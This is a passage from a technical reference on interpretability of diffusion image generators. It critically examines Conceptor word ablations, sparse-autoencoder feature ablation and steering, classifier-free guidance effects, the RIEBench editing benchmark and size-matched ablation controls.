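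GPT-5.2 then named the highest-scoring features from their top pictures. For "doctor" in Stable Diffusion XL, the names included "female doctor" and "doctor in a framed portrait". Two vision-language models checked how often such attributes appeared in ordinary output. For profession prompts, they appeared on average in 20.5% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 19.4% from Stable Diffusion XL. Attributes from OpenBias, an earlier method, appeared in 94.1%, but a large gap is expected because OpenBias is designed to find attributes that dominate the output.

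In a study, 25 participants confirmed that the attributes are rare. Each looked at ten pictures for each of five professions and counted how many showed each of six attributes. The average count ranged from 0.7 out of ten for "CEO" to 2.6 for "sheriff".

These checks don't confirm that the features are named correctly, because an invented attribute, such as "doctor with a parrot", would also be rare. The stronger evidence for a name is that the feature's top pictures share the attribute. This evidence was less clear on FLUX.1[schnell], where more of the high-scoring features were hard to interpret and their activity was often spread over the picture.

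Sreelatha and colleagues also made the output more balanced by adding the rare attributes to the prompts. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a measure of how far the attributes were from an even distribution fell from 0.50 to 0.22. This shows that the model can generate the attributes when the prompt names them. The experiment didn't alter the features directly, so it doesn't show that the features cause the attributes to appear.

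### Features that detect and features that produce

Top examples, layout maps and minority scores all depend on when a feature is active, which the SAE's encoder determines. The feature's effect on the picture depends on its decoder direction and on how later layers respond to it, so a feature that reliably detects tigers can still do little to produce them.

Researchers first measured this distinction in language models. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) lists, for each feature, the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would promote most if applied directly to the model's output. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how much the probability of a listed token rises when the researchers amplify the feature after the neutral words "In my experience,".

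Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in the language model Gemma 2 was strongly active on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect on the text. Another had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about hair. Features mostly detected concepts in the input in early layers and produced them in the output in late layers. Dropping features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective.

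*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features with the highest activation statistics is not the best way to steer a model. The scores used to pick out features for Barack Obama or bears are such statistics.

The language-model scores don't transfer directly to image generators, which have no output vocabulary and rerun all their layers at every denoising step. But the same distinction applies. Xu and colleagues suggest it as one reason that adding a feature's direction can change other parts of the picture, even when the feature matches a search phrase well.

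It may matter even more for RAIGen, which takes its features from the last denoising step. When Tinaz and colleagues edited features in the same part of Stable Diffusion 1.4 near the end of generation, only small details changed. A "female doctor" feature found at that step probably detects a woman the model has already drawn.

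## Removing words from a decomposition

A high coefficient doesn't show that a picture depends on a word, so Chefer and colleagues also edited Conceptor's word lists and looked at how the pictures changed. For single pictures, they removed words until only those that seemed indispensable remained. For other pictures, they raised or lowered one word's coefficient and kept the rest fixed.

### Reducing 50 words to two

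The first test starts with one picture, say of a snake, and Conceptor's 50 words for "snake". As the paper describes it, the program works like this:

1. Set one word's coefficient to zero.
2. Generate the picture again from the same seed.
3. Compute the CLIP similarity between the new picture and the original.
4. If the similarity is above 95 out of 100, discard the word for good. Otherwise, put it back.
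5. Go on to the next word. After the last one, start another round with the words that remain, and stop when a whole round discards nothing.

The program compares each new picture with the original, not with the previous one, so small losses can't add up unnoticed. When it stops, the remaining words still produce a picture that scores above 95, and removing any one of them would bring the score to 95 or lower. On their project page, Chefer and colleagues say that these words "caused the generation of the image".

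Testing every possible subset of 50 words would require generating about $10^{15}$ pictures, while this procedure needs at most 1,275. But the result can depend on the order in which the program tries the words. Suppose the list contains "gecko" and "lizard", and either word is enough to give the snake its scaly head. Removing either one leaves the similarity at 97, but removing both lowers it to 88.

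| Tried first | Result | Tried second | Result | Word that looks essential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gecko | 97, discarded | lizard | 88, kept | lizard |
| lizard | 97, discarded | gecko | 88, kept | gecko |

Another round doesn't help, because the program never restores a discarded word. The same problem occurs with words that have small effects. If removing any one of ten words lowers the similarity by one point, the program discards the first four it tries and keeps the other six, although all ten matter equally.

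### How the released code differs from the paper

The notebook that Google Research (2023) released for this test partly deals with the order problem. It treats words as near-synonyms if their CLIP text vectors have a similarity above 0.95, and it removes near-synonyms together. If "gecko" and "lizard" met that condition, removing them together would cause the drop to 88, so the program would keep both. It also tries removing the words with the lowest coefficients first, so of two interchangeable words, it keeps the one with the higher coefficient.

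This doesn't help with words that differ in meaning but have a similar effect on the picture. Chefer and colleagues decomposed one snake picture into "twisted" and "gecko" and another into "hose" and "gecko". The two pictures may need different words, or "twisted" and "hose" could both supply a long, winding body, in which case removing words in a different order might have left the other one.

The notebook also uses a cut-off of 93 out of 100 instead of the paper's 95, so if removing a word leaves the similarity at 94, the notebook discards the word but the paper's rule would keep it. The paper sets its cut-off so that the program ignores minor changes such as a slight shift in pose. Either cut-off could also discard a word that only adds a ring to someone's hand. The researchers don't report how many words remain on average or how much the cut-off affects the result.

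A bigger difference is the picture used for comparison. The notebook displays the picture generated from the original prompt but measures similarity to the one generated from the pseudo-token. There is a practical reason for this. Pictures from the pseudo-tokens had an average CLIP similarity of only 86.2 to the originals, although that figure may come from another version of CLIP. With a cut-off of 95 against the original, a typical picture would score too low before the program removed any words, so the program would keep nearly all of them. With the notebook's method, though, the surviving words explain the snake in the pseudo-token's picture, which may differ from the snake in the original.

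The code also excludes some words from the decomposition. In Chefer and colleagues' example training command, an option removes the concept's own tokens from the dictionary. The notebook then sets to zero the coefficient of any word too close to the concept's name. This is reasonable, since explaining a snake as a "snake" is uninformative. But with these settings, "gecko" is essential only among the words that remain after these exclusions.

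Google Research rescales the pseudo-token to a fixed length after every removal. Suppose two words have perpendicular embeddings of length 1 and coefficients of 0.8 and 0.6, so their sum has length 1. Removing the second word leaves a vector of length 0.8, and rescaling it to length 1 raises the first word's coefficient from 0.8 to 1. Rescaling keeps unusual vector lengths from affecting the picture, but it also changes the remaining coefficients, so the procedure isn't strictly an ablation.

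When only two words remain, we should expect both to seem necessary. Removing "gecko" leaves the rescaled pseudo-token pointing in exactly the direction of "twisted", so the picture will be much like one from the prompt "a photo of a twisted" and probably won't look like the same snake. The finding that two words out of 50 are enough to produce the snake is more informative.

### Camels, painters and presidents

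Several of the published decompositions combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another:

| Picture | Surviving words | Interpretation by Chefer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Snake | hose, gecko | Body shape from the hose, head and skin from the gecko |
| Camel | giraffe, cashmere | Skin texture and colour from the cashmere |
| Sweet peppers | fingers, pepper | Shape from the fingers, appearance from the pepper |
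| Frog | toad, Kermit | Overall appearance from the toad, colour from Kermit |

The similarity score can't show which part of a picture comes from which word. People have to compare pictures by eye to judge that, and the notebook helps by generating one picture from each remaining word alone.

The largest test used 100 new pictures for "painter". For 67 of them, the reduced decomposition still contained at least one famous artist's name. Removing these names completely changed the painting within the picture or made it disappear. One picture's decomposition was reduced to "electrician", "Monet" and "brush", although the prompt had not mentioned Monet. Removing "Monet" made the painting disappear.

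The count of 67 is better evidence than a few selected examples. However, Monet and Picasso are at the top of the list for "painter". If the researchers used the order in the notebook, the program tried to remove these names last, after it had removed many possible substitutes. The result may also not extend to Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose printed words for "painter" include no artists.

Chefer and colleagues ran a similar test on concepts whose lists contain many famous people. For "composer", "movie star", "president" and "rapper", they removed all the famous names at once. The names removed for "composer" included Schubert, Beethoven, Chopin, Mozart, Brahms and Wagner. They judged the new pictures to be much less like the originals but gave no scores.

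The researchers removed "Trump" from the decomposition of one picture of a president, changing only that word's coefficient, and the president came to resemble Obama. They conclude that the model mixes features of both men, and suggest that diffusion models can memorize by blending training examples as well as by copying a single one.

The change in the picture is good evidence that the pseudo-token mixes "Obama" and "Trump". Suppose "Obama" supplies 40% of the total weight, "Trump" 30% and all other words 30%. Removing "Trump" raises the share of "Obama" to 57%, so the face should look more like Obama's. The same would happen with any mix that contains both names, so the change doesn't show whether the model uses such a mix when it receives the word "president".

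### Double meanings and biased words

Some concept names have two meanings. For "big apple", the model drew an apple and New York City as separate things. For "crane", it drew only a construction crane, but lowering the coefficient of "stork" changed the machine's shape. Chefer and colleagues infer that the model uses both meanings at once, taking the appearance from the machine and the shape from the bird.

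A simpler explanation is that construction cranes look a bit like long-necked birds, which is how they got their name. The word "stork" could therefore help Conceptor reproduce the machine's outline even if the model did not associate the prompt "crane" with birds. To test this, someone could decompose pictures of the same machine generated from a prompt without the word "crane". If "stork" still appeared on the list, the double meaning would not be needed to explain it.

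One word can also affect several parts of an image. In a picture of a professor, "nerdy" influenced his baldness, glasses and suit, and the library behind him.

The researchers used the same technique to reduce social biases. For "secretary" and "nurse", they lowered the coefficients of words for women until the pictures no longer seemed biased. They did the same with "men" in "professor" and with the words for obesity in "opera singer". For each concept, they show pictures from eight seeds that are less biased and keep most other features.

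The "before" pictures come from the original prompt, while the "after" pictures come from the edited pseudo-token. Some of the difference could therefore come from replacing the prompt with a pseudo-token, not from removing words. A fairer comparison would use the unedited pseudo-token for the "before" pictures. The examples also leave out "journalist", so its link to "jews" remains untested.

### Comparison with PCA and random removals

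Chefer and colleagues contrast the words with the components that PCA finds in the U-Net's activations. They removed the top five components, one at a time, for "painter", "bird", "happiness" and "marketplace colors of Marrakech". Most removals caused no coherent change in meaning across the test pictures. They conclude that people can't interpret these components and that PCA therefore fails as an explanation.

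This is a fair criticism of PCA, which isn't designed to find meaningful directions, but it is weaker evidence that the words are the right parts. The text encoder was trained on words, so moving a pseudo-token towards or away from a word's embedding is likely to change the picture in a way people can name. The researchers also tested PCA more strictly. They looked for a consistent effect of each component over several pictures, but they show the effect of "stork" or "Trump" on only one.

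Since the seed and all other settings stay the same, removing a word clearly causes the change in the picture. A more useful comparison would be to remove random words with similar weights and see whether the picture changes just as much, but no such comparison is reported.

*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) compared pictures generated from slightly different prompts with the same seed. The denoising process was so unstable that it was hard to relate changes in the pictures to the measured relevance of individual words. The study used its own type of diffusion model, but if Stable Diffusion is similarly sensitive, removing almost any word with a large coefficient could change a picture a lot.

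For "painter", the control could remove non-artist words, such as "studio" and "brushes", with the same total weight as the artists' names. If the painting disappeared just as often, the effect would not be specific to the names. For the snake, a researcher could try other pairs of words from the same list. The explanation "twisted" plus "gecko" would be much more convincing if hardly any other pair produced a picture above the cut-off.

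### Words that change their meaning in the mix

Another limitation of the single-picture test, which Chefer and colleagues acknowledge, is that a word's effect depends on the other words in the mix. In the mix for "bridge", for example, "link" adds a solid span instead of a video-game character. "Coconut" also has a different effect in the mix for "palm tree" than alone.

Removal tests are useful because they show what a word does in its actual context. Someone who only read the list for "bridge" might think that the model had confused bridges with a video game. But each result applies only to the mix of words tested. "Gecko" may have a different effect after the program has discarded 48 other words than it had in the full list. The effects of separate removals also can't be added together. In the example with "gecko" and "lizard", removing either word alone lowers the score by 3 points,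 but removing both lowers it by 12 instead of 6.

A later method, *CusConcept* (2024), separates the parts more strictly. The user chooses several kinds of attribute for an image, and the method learns a weighted word list and a token for each kind, plus a token for the object. To remove the attributes, the user generates a picture from the object token alone, though the object in it doesn't always match the one in the original image.

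### Explaining a substitute

The biggest difficulty with all these tests is that they remove words from the pseudo-token, a substitute that Conceptor trained to produce pictures similar to those from the prompt "a photo of a snake". The original prompt has no coefficient for "gecko" to set to zero. Removing "gecko" shows how the substitute works, but the model may produce a snake in a different way when it receives the original prompt.

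By analogy, 5 is the sum of 2 and 3, and removing the 3 changes the sum. This doesn't show that someone who wrote down 5 got it by adding 2 and 3. They could have added 1 and 4, or not added anything.

Chefer and colleagues give some reasons to think that the pseudo-token captures what the model knows about the concept. It works better than the concept's name for denoising new pictures, and with the same seed it reproduces many details of the pictures generated from the name. The second reason has some force because the same U-Net processes both prompts, so if they lead to similar pictures from the same noise, they probably give it similar information. But two prompts can give similar information without being made of the same parts, and the researchers note that many combinations of words produce the same pseudo-token.

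"The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models" also tests Conceptor on photographs of a monster toy that Stable Diffusion didn't know. The list included "woolly", "Domo", "crab" and "shrimp", which the paper relates to the toy's fur, body shape and unusual limbs. The paper presents this as evidence that the method gives meaningful results even for unfamiliar objects. But the model had no stored concept of the toy to decompose and had not generated the photographs from any prompt, so Conceptor can produce a sensible list just by finding words that help the model draw something similar. The reconstructions were worse for unfamiliar objects, so a poor match can at least be a warning that the list may not describe a concept the model has stored.

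To test the original claim about snakes, researchers would have to intervene while the model processes the word "snake". A related method, Diffusion Lens, generates pictures from intermediate layers of the text encoder to show how a concept takes shape there, according to *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026). Other researchers have used causal interventions to find where CLIP's text encoder stores knowledge about visual attributes. *DreamReader* offers tools for removing or replacing activations in chosen parts of the model at chosen denoising steps. With such tools, a researcher could subtract a "gecko" direction from the encoded prompt and check whether the snake's head and skin change.

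Even this experiment would be hard to do cleanly, because the text encoder reads from left to right and the padding after "snake" can carry information about it. *STEDiff* (2026) reports that the padding vectors matter for image quality and are so entangled that nobody can manipulate one concept in isolation. If a researcher subtracted "gecko" only at the position of "snake", it could still reach the U-Net through the padding.

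## Switching activation features off and on

Removing a word from a Conceptor list tests a substitute for the prompt. A sparse autoencoder allows tests on the real prompt, because its encoder calculates coefficients from the model's activations for that prompt. If a feature for scaly skin is active while the model generates an image of a snake, a researcher can remove that feature from the activation and run the rest of the network to complete the image.

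### What zero ablation removes

An activation is the sum of the SAE's offset, its active features and the reconstruction error:

$$x = b + \sum_j c_j f_j + e$$

Zero ablation of feature $i$ sets $c_i$ to zero and leaves every other term alone, including the error. In practice this means subtracting the coefficient times the decoder direction from the original activation:

$$x' = x - c_i f_i$$

Take the activation $(4.3, 1.8)$ and a dictionary whose two features are the axes, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with no offset. Suppose the encoder returns the coefficients $(4,2)$. The reconstruction is then $(4,2)$ and the error is $(0.3,-0.2)$. Zeroing the first feature gives

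$$(4.3,1.8)-4\cdot(1,0)=(0.3,1.8)$$

A simpler program might set the first coefficient to zero, run the decoder and pass the result, $(0,2)$, to the network. This removes the reconstruction error along with the feature, so the activation moves by $(-4.3,0.2)$ instead of $(-4,0)$, and any change in the picture could come from either removal. In practice, replacing a block's update with its reconstruction changes the picture even when no feature is removed.

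One could correct for this by using the picture from the unedited reconstruction as the baseline, because going from $(4,2)$ to $(0,2)$ is again a change of $(-4,0)$. But the network would then be running on reconstructed activations instead of its own, and later layers might respond differently to the missing feature. Surkov and colleagues therefore edit the original activation.

The first number in the example ends at 0.3 rather than zero because the SAE attributed only 4 of the 4.3 units to the feature and left the rest in the error. Zero ablation removes what the dictionary assigns to a feature, which may be less than what the model stores in that direction. Removing everything along the direction would give $(0,1.8)$, but in a real dictionary that would also damage other features. For instance, a feature with direction $(0.6,0.8)$ and coefficient 5 would lose the 3 units it contributes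 along the first axis.

Zero is a natural replacement value for an SAE feature. In the SAEs with 160 active features out of 5,120, a feature is inactive at about 97% of locations on average, so the network usually processes activations without it. Neurons have no comparable neutral value, so researchers who switch off neurons or whole layers often substitute an average.

### Subtracting more than the feature supplied

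For their feature visualizations, Surkov and colleagues add a multiple $\beta$ of the feature's own contribution at every location:

$$x' = x + \beta\, c_i f_i$$

This edit is zero ablation when $\beta=-1$. But the pictures they present as showing a feature turned off use $\beta=-6$, which leaves the feature at minus five times its original strength. Their editing app instead adds or subtracts a fixed amount wherever the user paints. The table compares these edits at three locations where a feature has the coefficients 4, 1 and 0.

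| Edit | First location | Second location | Third location |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero ablation ($\beta=-1$) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\beta=-6$ | −20 | −5 | 0 |
| Subtracting 3 everywhere | 1 | −2 | −3 |

Subtracting a fixed amount can leave part of the feature in some places and push it below zero in others. With $\beta=-6$, the edit affects only places where the feature was active, but it subtracts far more than is needed to remove the feature.

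In the picture of the sloth professor at a barbecue, Surkov and colleagues applied $\beta=-6$ to the nine most active features of down.2.1. One edit removed the chains of lights, another removed the umbrellas and tents, and a third removed the cartoon-like face of the sloth. A fourth changed the type of suit. These results show that the directions affect the content that their maps suggest. They do not show whether the lights would also disappear at $\beta=-1$, which would determine whether the picture depended on the feature at its ordinary strength. An activation with a coefficient of −20 may be unlike anything the later layers processed in training, so they could respond to the unusual value itself.

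Adding a fixed amount of a feature's direction is more useful than multiplying its coefficient for switching the feature on, because a coefficient of zero stays at zero when multiplied. Giving a pirate's face the texture of a tiger, for example, requires adding the tiger direction. This is called steering, and it shows how the direction can change a picture, while ablation shows whether a particular picture depended on it.

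Researchers also have to choose where in the image to edit a feature. Zeroing it across the whole image removes its full contribution at that layer. Editing it only inside a mask, such as the outline of a dress, tests the feature's effect in that region and lets researchers measure damage elsewhere separately. The mask limits only where the change enters the network. Self-attention in later layers can carry the change to other locations, so the background can still change even if the mask is drawn perfectly.

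Shabalin and colleagues added features' decoder directions to chosen areas of FLUX.1's image stream. The result often matched the pictures that most activated the feature, but only when the prompt was already related to it. For example, a feature for anime style changed the picture for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". They steered only during the first five of seven denoising steps because steering at all seven produced visible artifacts. Subtracting features was harder than adding them. It worked in some cases, but it removed only small details and needed much more complex prompts.

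That difference calls for caution in ablation studies, because adding a strong direction can impose something new on the picture, while removing one feature leaves in place any others that carry the same information. Surkov and colleagues also steered FLUX.1, but they added the feature to the output of every layer from layer 18 onwards, so their pictures provide little evidence of what the feature does at layer 18 alone.

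### Edits under guidance

Under classifier-free guidance, an edit can enter the prompted pass, the unprompted pass or both. Suppose that adding a feature would shift either prediction by $\delta$. As shown at the start of this reference, the combined prediction shifts by $s\delta$ if only the prompted pass gets the edit, and by just $\delta$ if both do. Adding the feature in the prompted pass and subtracting it in the unprompted one gives

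$$-\delta + s\,[\delta-(-\delta)] = (2s-1)\,\delta$$

At a guidance scale of 7.5, the three shifts are $7.5\delta$, $\delta$ and $14\delta$.

Surkov and colleagues saw this effect when they moved their features from SDXL Turbo, which runs without guidance by default, to the base Stable Diffusion XL model, which uses it. When they added a tiger-texture feature to both passes at twice the usual strength, no tiger texture was visible. Adding it to the prompted pass alone worked, and opposite edits in the two passes worked best. By the formula, opposite edits are almost twice as strong as an edit to the prompted pass alone, which may partly explain why they looked best.

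The calculation is only approximate, because the network is nonlinear and the same edit can shift the two predictions differently. For ablation there is a further complication. Opposite edits would remove the feature from the prompted pass and add it to the unprompted one, which is no longer a plain removal. If a researcher instead zeroes the feature wherever it is active, and this shifts the prompted prediction by $\delta_p$ and the unprompted one by $\delta_u$, the combined shift is

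$$s\,\delta_p-(s-1)\,\delta_u$$

A tiger feature is probably inactive without the prompt, so $\delta_u$ is close to zero and guidance amplifies the effect of removing the feature. A feature for the image border may be equally active in both passes, in which case most of the effect of removing it cancels. The border feature would then look less important than the tiger feature, even if removing it changed each prediction just as much. To compare features fairly under guidance, researchers have to report which passes they edited.

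### RIEBench: moving features between two pictures

To measure such effects on many pictures, Surkov and colleagues built RIEBench, a benchmark that moves features from one generation to another. It uses pairs of prompts from PIEBench, an existing image-editing benchmark. In one pair, the original prompt is "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the edit prompt replaces the bunny with a pig. SDXL Turbo generates both pictures from the same starting noise in four steps. The program then generates the bunny picture again while adding features from the pig and subtracting features of the bunny.

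A segmentation model outlines the relevant part of each picture. The researchers wrote the instructions for it by hand for the first 50 pairs in each of nine categories, and kept only those pairs where both pictures had the right content and the outlines selected it correctly. This left 296 pairs:

| What the edit does | Pairs |
|---|---|
| New style | 47 |
| New background | 46 |
| Object removed | 43 |
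| Object replaced | 36 |
| New colour | 30 |
| Object added | 27 |
| New material | 26 |
| New content | 21 |
| New pose | 20 |

The program ranks features by the kind of score described earlier, which is a feature's share of the total activity inside the pig's outline minus its share inside the rabbit's. It first averages the coefficients over the outlined locations and the denoising steps. Suppose a snout feature makes up 5% of the activity in the pig and 1% in the rabbit, while a feature for long ears makes up 0.5% in the pig and 8% in the rabbit. Their scores are 0.04 and −0.075. The edit adds features from the top of the ranking, such as the snout, and subtracts features from the bottom, such as the ears. The program computes scores within each of the four blocks, then ranks the features from all blocks together.

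Adding and deleting objects require different outlines from the other categories. To add an object, the program uses the object's outline from the edited picture in both pictures, because the original has no such object. To delete one, it compares the object with its surroundings in the original picture. It then subtracts the features typical of the object and adds those typical of the surroundings, so even deletion is not a pure ablation.

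The researchers score the result by its CLIP similarity to the edit prompt, which should rise, and its LPIPS distance from the original picture, which should stay low. They vary how many features they move and how strongly, so each method gets a curve instead of a single score. However, LPIPS covers the whole picture, so replacing the rabbit's face increases the distance, as does damaging the grass behind it.

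Surkov and colleagues compared their best SAEs with two alternatives. One moved the activations of individual neurons from the MLPs inside the four blocks, chosen by a similar ranking. The other, which used no dictionary, added the average block update inside the pig's outline and subtracted the average update inside the rabbit's.

In most categories, they report no significant differences between the three methods at the same LPIPS, but the exceptions are considerable. SAE features and plain activation differences did better than neurons at changing content, colour, material and style, while neurons were best at changing objects when edits could alter the picture a lot. None changed poses well.

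The SAE edits did have the advantage of moving far fewer units, 40 to 640 features compared with 12,800 to 204,800 neurons. The largest neuron edit moved all 51,200 neurons in each of the four blocks, so it no longer selected among them. A person could look through 40 features to learn what an edit consists of, but 12,800 neurons are too many.

Plain activation differences worked equally well without using any features, so RIEBench doesn't show that an SAE improves editing. The SAE's advantage is that it helps explain the edit. There is a similar debate about language models. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs were not competitive with simple baselines at detecting concepts or steering text, while Arad and colleagues argue that the poor results are partly due to the choice of features.

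The larger SAE edits are also less informative than the smaller ones. As the program moves more features, their sum approaches the plain activation difference, apart from the reconstruction error, so success with 640 features follows partly from good reconstruction. An edit that succeeds with only 40 is better evidence that a few features contain most of the difference between a pig and a rabbit. The benchmark doesn't test what any single feature does, because the edits always move many at once.

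The edit fails on poses because the program averages each feature over the outline and adds the same vector throughout the masked area. If a dog sits in one picture and stands in the other, many of the same features may be active in different places. Averaging discards those locations, so the features get scores near zero, and a constant vector couldn't raise the dog's legs anyway. The failure is therefore stronger evidence that this kind of edit is limited than that the SAE lacks features for pose.

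### What the blocks seem to do

Surkov and colleagues counted how many of the program's chosen features came from each block. Block up.0.1 supplied the most for changes of colour, material, background and style, and up.0.0 supplied the most for the other five categories. Few came from mid.0 or down.2.1.

The low count for down.2.1 surprised the researchers, because switching off that block changes the whole composition and its features had strong effects in their app. The benchmark's design could explain this. The two prompts in a pair are nearly identical and their pictures start from the same noise, so the pictures often share a composition. A feature that places one animal in the middle of the frame is equally active for the pig and the rabbit, so its score is close to zero.

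The program ranks features by their coefficients before it tries any edit, so the count measures where the activity differs. Surkov and colleagues conclude from it that mid.0 has little causal effect on the picture, but a rarely chosen block could still have a large effect. Comparing effects would require making equally large changes in one block at a time. The scores also depend on how a block spreads its activity across features. If one block represents fur with a single feature and another with ten, each of the ten gets a smaller share and is less likely to rank near the top.

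The edits on the sloth picture are more direct evidence, although they cover only nine features per block:

- In down.2.1, turning features down or up removed, strengthened or replaced whole elements of the scene, such as party decorations and clothing.
- In up.0.0, six of the nine features had the effect that their maps and top pictures suggested. These included features for collars, suit buttons and the upper part of a tent. The other three did not.
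- In up.0.1, the effects stayed local and mostly concerned light, colour and texture. Turning a feature up and turning it down often had opposite results, such as orange instead of blue.
- In mid.0, most edits had very subtle effects, even though people could easily see what the features responded to.

One feature in mid.0 was reliably active on the lower right part of faces, but increasing or decreasing its activation hardly changed the faces. This is a clear example in a diffusion model of the difference between detecting something and producing it. The researchers consider mid.0 the least understood of the four blocks.

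Surkov and colleagues also switched on single features by themselves. With an empty prompt, they replaced a block's whole update with one decoder direction. They set its strength to ten times the feature's average coefficient when active, to make up for the other features the edit had removed. Features of down.2.1 often produced objects related to their top pictures, which suggests that some of them can start a motif without help from the prompt. Features of up.0.1 produced something like a texture sample, and those of up.0.0 produced abstract pictures that were hard to relate to anything. The researchers suspect that features in up.0.0 work only together with suitable features in other blocks. If that is right, ablating such a feature will change some pictures but not others, depending on which other features are active.

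From these results they propose, as a preliminary hypothesis, that down.2.1 sets the composition, mid.0 encodes low-level meaning, up.0.0 adds details and up.0.1 fills in colour, texture and style. This fits most of the edits, but the evidence for mid.0 is weak.

### One feature against a dense direction

RIEBench edits move at least 40 features and need a finished example of the target. Xu and colleagues instead tested single features that a user can find with a text search. Their benchmark has 1,000 cases, with ten prompts for each of 100 target concepts. The targets are changes of colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance, and local state or shape. Some prompts don't specify the attribute, and others specify a conflicting one, such as a dress of another colour when the user wants a red one.

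For each case, the model first generates a picture from the original prompt, and a segmentation model outlines the object. The program then generates the picture again from the same noise and adds the chosen feature's direction inside the outline at every denoising step:

$$h' = h + M\rho R(t)\,\hat u$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one location, and $M$ is 1 inside the outline and 0 outside. The vector $\hat u$ is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, $R(t)$ is the typical length of an activation at step $t$, and $\rho$ sets the strength. At $\rho=0.15$, the edit adds a vector 15% as long as a typical activation. Unlike raw coefficients, values of $\rho$ are comparable between features.

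Xu and colleagues use SigLIP 2 embeddings to measure how much closer the outlined area moves to the target phrase, and LPIPS to measure how much the image changes outside the outline. Measuring the two regions separately fixes the weakness in RIEBench's use of LPIPS.

The researchers compare each feature with a dense direction, computed from the difference between the activations for the original prompt and those for a prompt that describes the target. The dense direction has a large advantage because computing it requires generating the target picture first. The comparison covers SANA-Sprint, Nitro-1-PixArt and SANA, the slower model that SANA-Sprint is based on. The researchers reused SANA-Sprint's dictionaries for SANA. The figures below are averages over 15 dictionaries, and gains are in thousandths. The features come from a search that subtracts the embedding of a general phrase such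 as "dress".

| Model | Gain from one feature | Gain from dense direction | Share reached | Outside change, one feature | Outside change, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 30.6 | 38.8 | 79% | 0.160 | 0.147 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 19.9 | 29.0 | 69% | 0.052 | 0.060 |
| SANA | 28.4 | 34.8 | 82% | 0.239 | 0.219 |

These shares are high for one direction out of 18,432, chosen without seeing the target picture. The best dictionaries reached 86%, 78% and 86%. On Nitro-1-PixArt, however, the dense direction is a weak standard. Generating the picture from the target prompt gave a gain of 36.4, and one feature reached only 55% of that gain. A new prompt changes the surroundings much more, with an outside LPIPS of 0.29 on that model.

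The way the researchers chose the strength also inflates the gains. For each case and seed, they tried several values of $\rho$ and reported the largest gain. Suppose a feature has no real effect, and four strengths happen to give gains of +4, −3, +1 and −2. The average is zero, but the reported gain is +4. In another case, the four gains might be −1, +3, −4 and +2, and the reported gain would be +3. Over 1,000 such cases, the average reported gain would be clearly positive even though the feature has no effect.

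The shares are probably less inflated than the gains, because Xu and colleagues seem to have tuned the dense direction in the same way. But the shares still reflect what a user could get by making several versions of every picture and having a program pick the best. Using one strength for every picture might not work as well. A stricter test would choose the strength on some seeds and report the gain on others, or fix one strength for all 1,000 cases.

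The selection rule also doesn't account for changes outside the outline. For one feature, raising $\rho$ from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change outside the outline without increasing the gain. If the stronger edit had scored even slightly higher, the program would have chosen it. Stronger edits affect the surroundings more because later layers compute attention over the whole picture, so a larger change inside the outline also alters what other locations receive from it. Extra strength can't make an already red dress much redder, but it can still affect the street behind it.

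For the same reason, a large gain doesn't mean that the edit was precise. Searching with "dress" subtracted from "red dress" gave higher gains than searching with the full phrase in all 45 comparisons of dictionaries and models. On Nitro-1-PixArt, the subtraction usually reduced the outside change too, but on SANA it increased the outside change for every dictionary. The search uses only what activates a feature, which may differ from what the feature adds to the picture.

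### Controls for an ablation

Suppose a researcher zeroes a feature for hats and the hat disappears from the image. Before concluding that the model used the feature to draw the hat, the researcher has to rule out the possibility that almost any edit would have removed it.

If the seed, the prompt and all sampling settings stay the same, any difference between the images with and without the edit comes from the edit. Any noise the sampler adds during generation must also stay the same. But fixing the seed doesn't show that what the feature represents caused the change, because a hat that fills a few patches of the picture may vanish whenever something disturbs those patches.

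Removing other features tests this, but those features have to be active in the same picture, preferably in the same area. Choosing them at random from the whole dictionary is nearly useless, because most would be inactive at any given location and zeroing them there would change nothing. The hat feature would look special next to them merely because it was active.

Ablating the comparison features also has to change the activation by as much as ablating the hat feature does. Zeroing a feature moves the activation by the feature's coefficient times the length of its decoder direction. If the hat feature has a coefficient of 8, the comparison features have coefficients around 1, and all the directions are equally long, zeroing the hat feature makes a change about eight times as large. The researcher can scale up the comparison edits to match at every location, but they then subtract more than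 the features contributed, so they are no longer ablations.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, show how much such a control can change a conclusion. They studied image classifiers, which name the object in an existing picture, and removed whole blocks instead of SAE features. They replaced each block's output with its average over 256 reference pictures and measured the loss of accuracy on 50,000 test pictures. They then made a change of the same size at the same place, but shuffled its numbers among the channels so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. They repeated the shuffling ten times.

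In the smallest version of MambaVision, the real removals lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled changes lowered it by almost the same amount. The 90% confidence interval for the average difference ran from 0.044 points in one direction to 0.016 in the other. A ranking of the blocks based only on the removals would mostly have reflected how sensitive each position in the network was to any disturbance, rather than how important each block was.

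The control does detect meaningful content where it exists. Removing a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change in DeiT-Small, another classifier, and by up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T. In MambaVision, the two effects were nearly equal partly because each block matters so little. A removal that lowers accuracy by a third of a point can't exceed its control by much. Kousar and Zia therefore also compare the difference with the total damage. Relative to total damage, the accuracy difference in MambaVision was similar to that in Swin-T, but far below that in DeiT-Small.

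Shuffling can put large values into channels whose values are normally small. The network may then react to the unusual values, which would make the control look more harmful than it should. As a check, Kousar and Zia kept every value in its channel and flipped the sign of about half of them at random. This control resembles the real change more closely, since about half the channels stay the same. The pooled results for MambaVision were similar under both controls.

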